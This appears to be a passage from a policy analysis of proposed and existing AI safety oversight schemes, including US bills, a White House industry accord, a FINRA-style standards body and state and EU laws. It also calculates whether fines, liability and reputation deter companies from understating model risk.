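Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the proposal in September, when it would have required companies to host outside evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

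The power to block a release could prevent a disaster, but it also increases C, the shading model's term for the loss from crossing a threshold. If the regulator relied on the company's own tests, the company would have more reason to shade them than it has now. Government evaluators with good access would counter this by making shading easier to detect.

Liability for harm has the advantage that a victim wouldn't have to prove what the company believed when it wrote its risk report. A company that understated the risk and skimped on safeguards would have to pay if its model then caused damage. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the company's assets, so even full liability might not make it careful enough about the worst risks.

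### The White House accord

The White House unveiled its accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

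| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

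The pledges are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December, release several models and receive the audit long afterwards without missing any deadline.

Companies also had only four weeks to hire an auditor. Those already working with outside assessors could probably meet the deadline easily by extending an existing arrangement. The others might choose whoever was available, and an auditor still learning how to test frontier models would depend heavily on the company's staff.

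The accord could still have some legal force in practice. California's case against OpenAI treats public assurances about safety as potentially misleading, and a prosecutor might try the same argument against a company that advertised its audit but never let the auditor do the work.

### An industry standards body

Rubio-Licht reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay in which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under government supervision. The firms fund FINRA, but an individual firm doesn't choose its examiner. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious threat because most brokers need to be members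 to do business with the public.

This model would solve one of the main problems with hired auditors, since a company couldn't reward a lenient assessor with another contract. But the industry as a whole would still fund the body and could try to weaken its standards. The body would have only a few large members and might lose much of its income if one left. Companies free to leave could also escape an unwelcome finding by resigning. An AI version would need compulsory membership and close government supervision to match FINRA's power.

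Rubio-Licht also describes a proposal from Elon Musk that AI companies test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, and they have less reason to be lenient than a paid auditor. But a company could exaggerate a rival's risks to delay its release, or the two could agree to test each other leniently. Companies would also be reluctant to show competitors their unreleased models.

### Six questions for each scheme

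The table compares the schemes on features that affect the incentive to shade risk estimates. "Unsettled" means the answer depends on the final form of a proposal. The row for the accord covers the December commitments, and the row for the standards body assumes the body would copy FINRA.

| Scheme | Who picks the assessor? | Who pays? | Is the work back-checked? | What does a false report cost? | Are dissenters protected? | Are results published unedited? |
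|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | Not specified | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if they are employees | No, summaries with redactions |
| RAISE Act | The company, if it uses one | Not specified | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No specific protection | No, summaries with redactions |
| EU act and code | The company | Usually the company | The AI Office can run tests | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million | Yes, under EU whistleblower rules | No, summaries with removals |
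| Federal bills | The government, under the SAFE AI Act | Unsettled | Possible through government evaluations | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| White House accord | The company | The company | No commitment | No penalty | No commitment | No commitment |
| Standards body | The body | Member companies | Possible | Fines or expulsion | Unsettled | Unsettled |

None of the rules in force stops a company from choosing its own assessor. The Gujarat experiment took away that choice, among other changes. California and New York don't require an assessor, but they do require large developers to describe their approach to using third parties and to disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. A company could apparently comply by reporting almost no outside involvement.

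The EU has the strongest combination of penalties and checking, but its effect depends heavily on how often the AI Office uses its powers. California's protection for employees could matter more than its fine, because a colleague who saw the original estimate may be the only person able to show that someone changed it.

No scheme in force requires companies to publish an assessor's full results. Redaction keeps dangerous details secret, but companies could also use it to hide an embarrassing result, and their current contracts with assessors only partly prevent that.

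According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 is meant to let companies manage their own risks while government bodies verify their claims. The law relies much more on trust than on verification, since it gives the state summaries and incident reports but doesn't set up a team to repeat a company's tests. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

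### Whether a fine can outweigh a delay

Suppose that crossing a risk threshold would delay a launch and cost a company $50 million. To deter the company from understating its estimate, the expected penalty has to exceed that amount. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so even if the company were certain to get caught, it would come out $49 million ahead by understating the risk. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is $50,000.

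In the shading model, a company with a stake of C = 4 shades its estimate when the honest figure is between 10% and 12%. If that stake represents $50 million, a guaranteed fine of $1 million equals 0.08 on the same scale as C and reduces the net gain from shading to 3.92. The company then shades honest estimates up to 11.98% instead of 12%.

A prosecutor could count several false statements as separate violations, but would need 50 maximum fines to cancel the gain. The higher penalties in the earlier drafts wouldn't have cancelled the gain from a single false report either. California's original maximum was $10 million and New York's was $30 million for a repeat offence, so the two together would have come to $40 million.

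European fines can be large enough to deter misreporting. The maximum is 3% of annual revenue, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. That fine would deter a lie worth $50 million to the company if the chance of paying it were above one in twelve. However, the Commission might impose much less than the maximum, especially for a first offence.

Other liability can make up part of the difference in the United States. In its suit, California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It would take 20,000 violations to reach $50 million at that rate, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California also asks that OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

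Making a company surrender its profits from misreporting deters it only if detection is almost certain. A company that would have to give back its $50 million gain and pay a $1 million fine still profits on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 98%. A court can solve this by adding a much larger penalty, or a regulator can solve it by checking more often.

Reputation may be the strongest deterrent available now. If exposure would also cost the company $500 million in sales, a 10% chance of detection would be just enough to make honesty the more profitable choice. That loss depends on customers caring about the lie. A bank or government agency might well drop a supplier that had hidden a security risk, but many ordinary users probably wouldn't notice. Even a small fine could help, because it would come with an official finding that the company had misled the public.

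### The case against heavier rules

Outside tests cost money and can delay useful products, especially at small companies. This is one reason to apply the strictest duties only above a revenue threshold, as California and New York do. The Carnegie report also warns that lawmakers who act too early may lock in ineffective policies, although delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. A law might, for example, still require a particular test after every new model could pass it.

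The need for secrecy is another reason for caution, because any outsider with access to an unreleased model could leak it or have their account hacked. Full publication would also reveal dangerous details and show malicious users which safeguards had failed. These are good reasons to restrict what the public sees, but weaker reasons to withhold anything from a few vetted government inspectors.

There may also be too few skilled inspectors. One person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives companies' confidential risk summaries. If a law suddenly required several outside assessments of every frontier model, companies might have to use assessors who lacked the skills to find problems. Those assessments could be worse than none if they falsely reassured people.

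Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She thinks they also need measurement standards, ways to tell the right people about failed checks, and rules that make companies fix the problems found. Otherwise, an audit may become "a checkbox exercise", so an audit requirement alone might achieve very little.

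Heavy penalties could also lead honest companies to overstate risk. Suppose a company's honest estimate of a risk is 8%, and reaching the 10% threshold would require $10 million in safeguards. If the company reports 8%, there is a 2% chance that a court will later wrongly decide it understated the risk and fine it $1 billion. The expected fine is $20 million, twice the cost of the safeguards, so the company reports 10% and adds them.

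Some overstatement would be acceptable, because unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones. But if every company declared every model dangerous, the declarations would no longer help anyone decide which models needed attention. Companies might also run fewer tests, since a company that hasn't measured a risk has less to misreport.

More frequent checking reduces this problem because it allows smaller fines. In the earlier example of back-checks, checking every report instead of one in ten cut the fine needed to deter a lie worth $50 million from $1 billion to about $100 million. With that fine, the honest company's expected loss from a wrong verdict falls to $2 million, which is less than the cost of the unnecessary safeguards, so it reports 8%. This assumes that the extra checks don't produce more wrong verdicts, so inspectors would have to be skilled enough to tell a shaded estimate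 from an honest disagreement.
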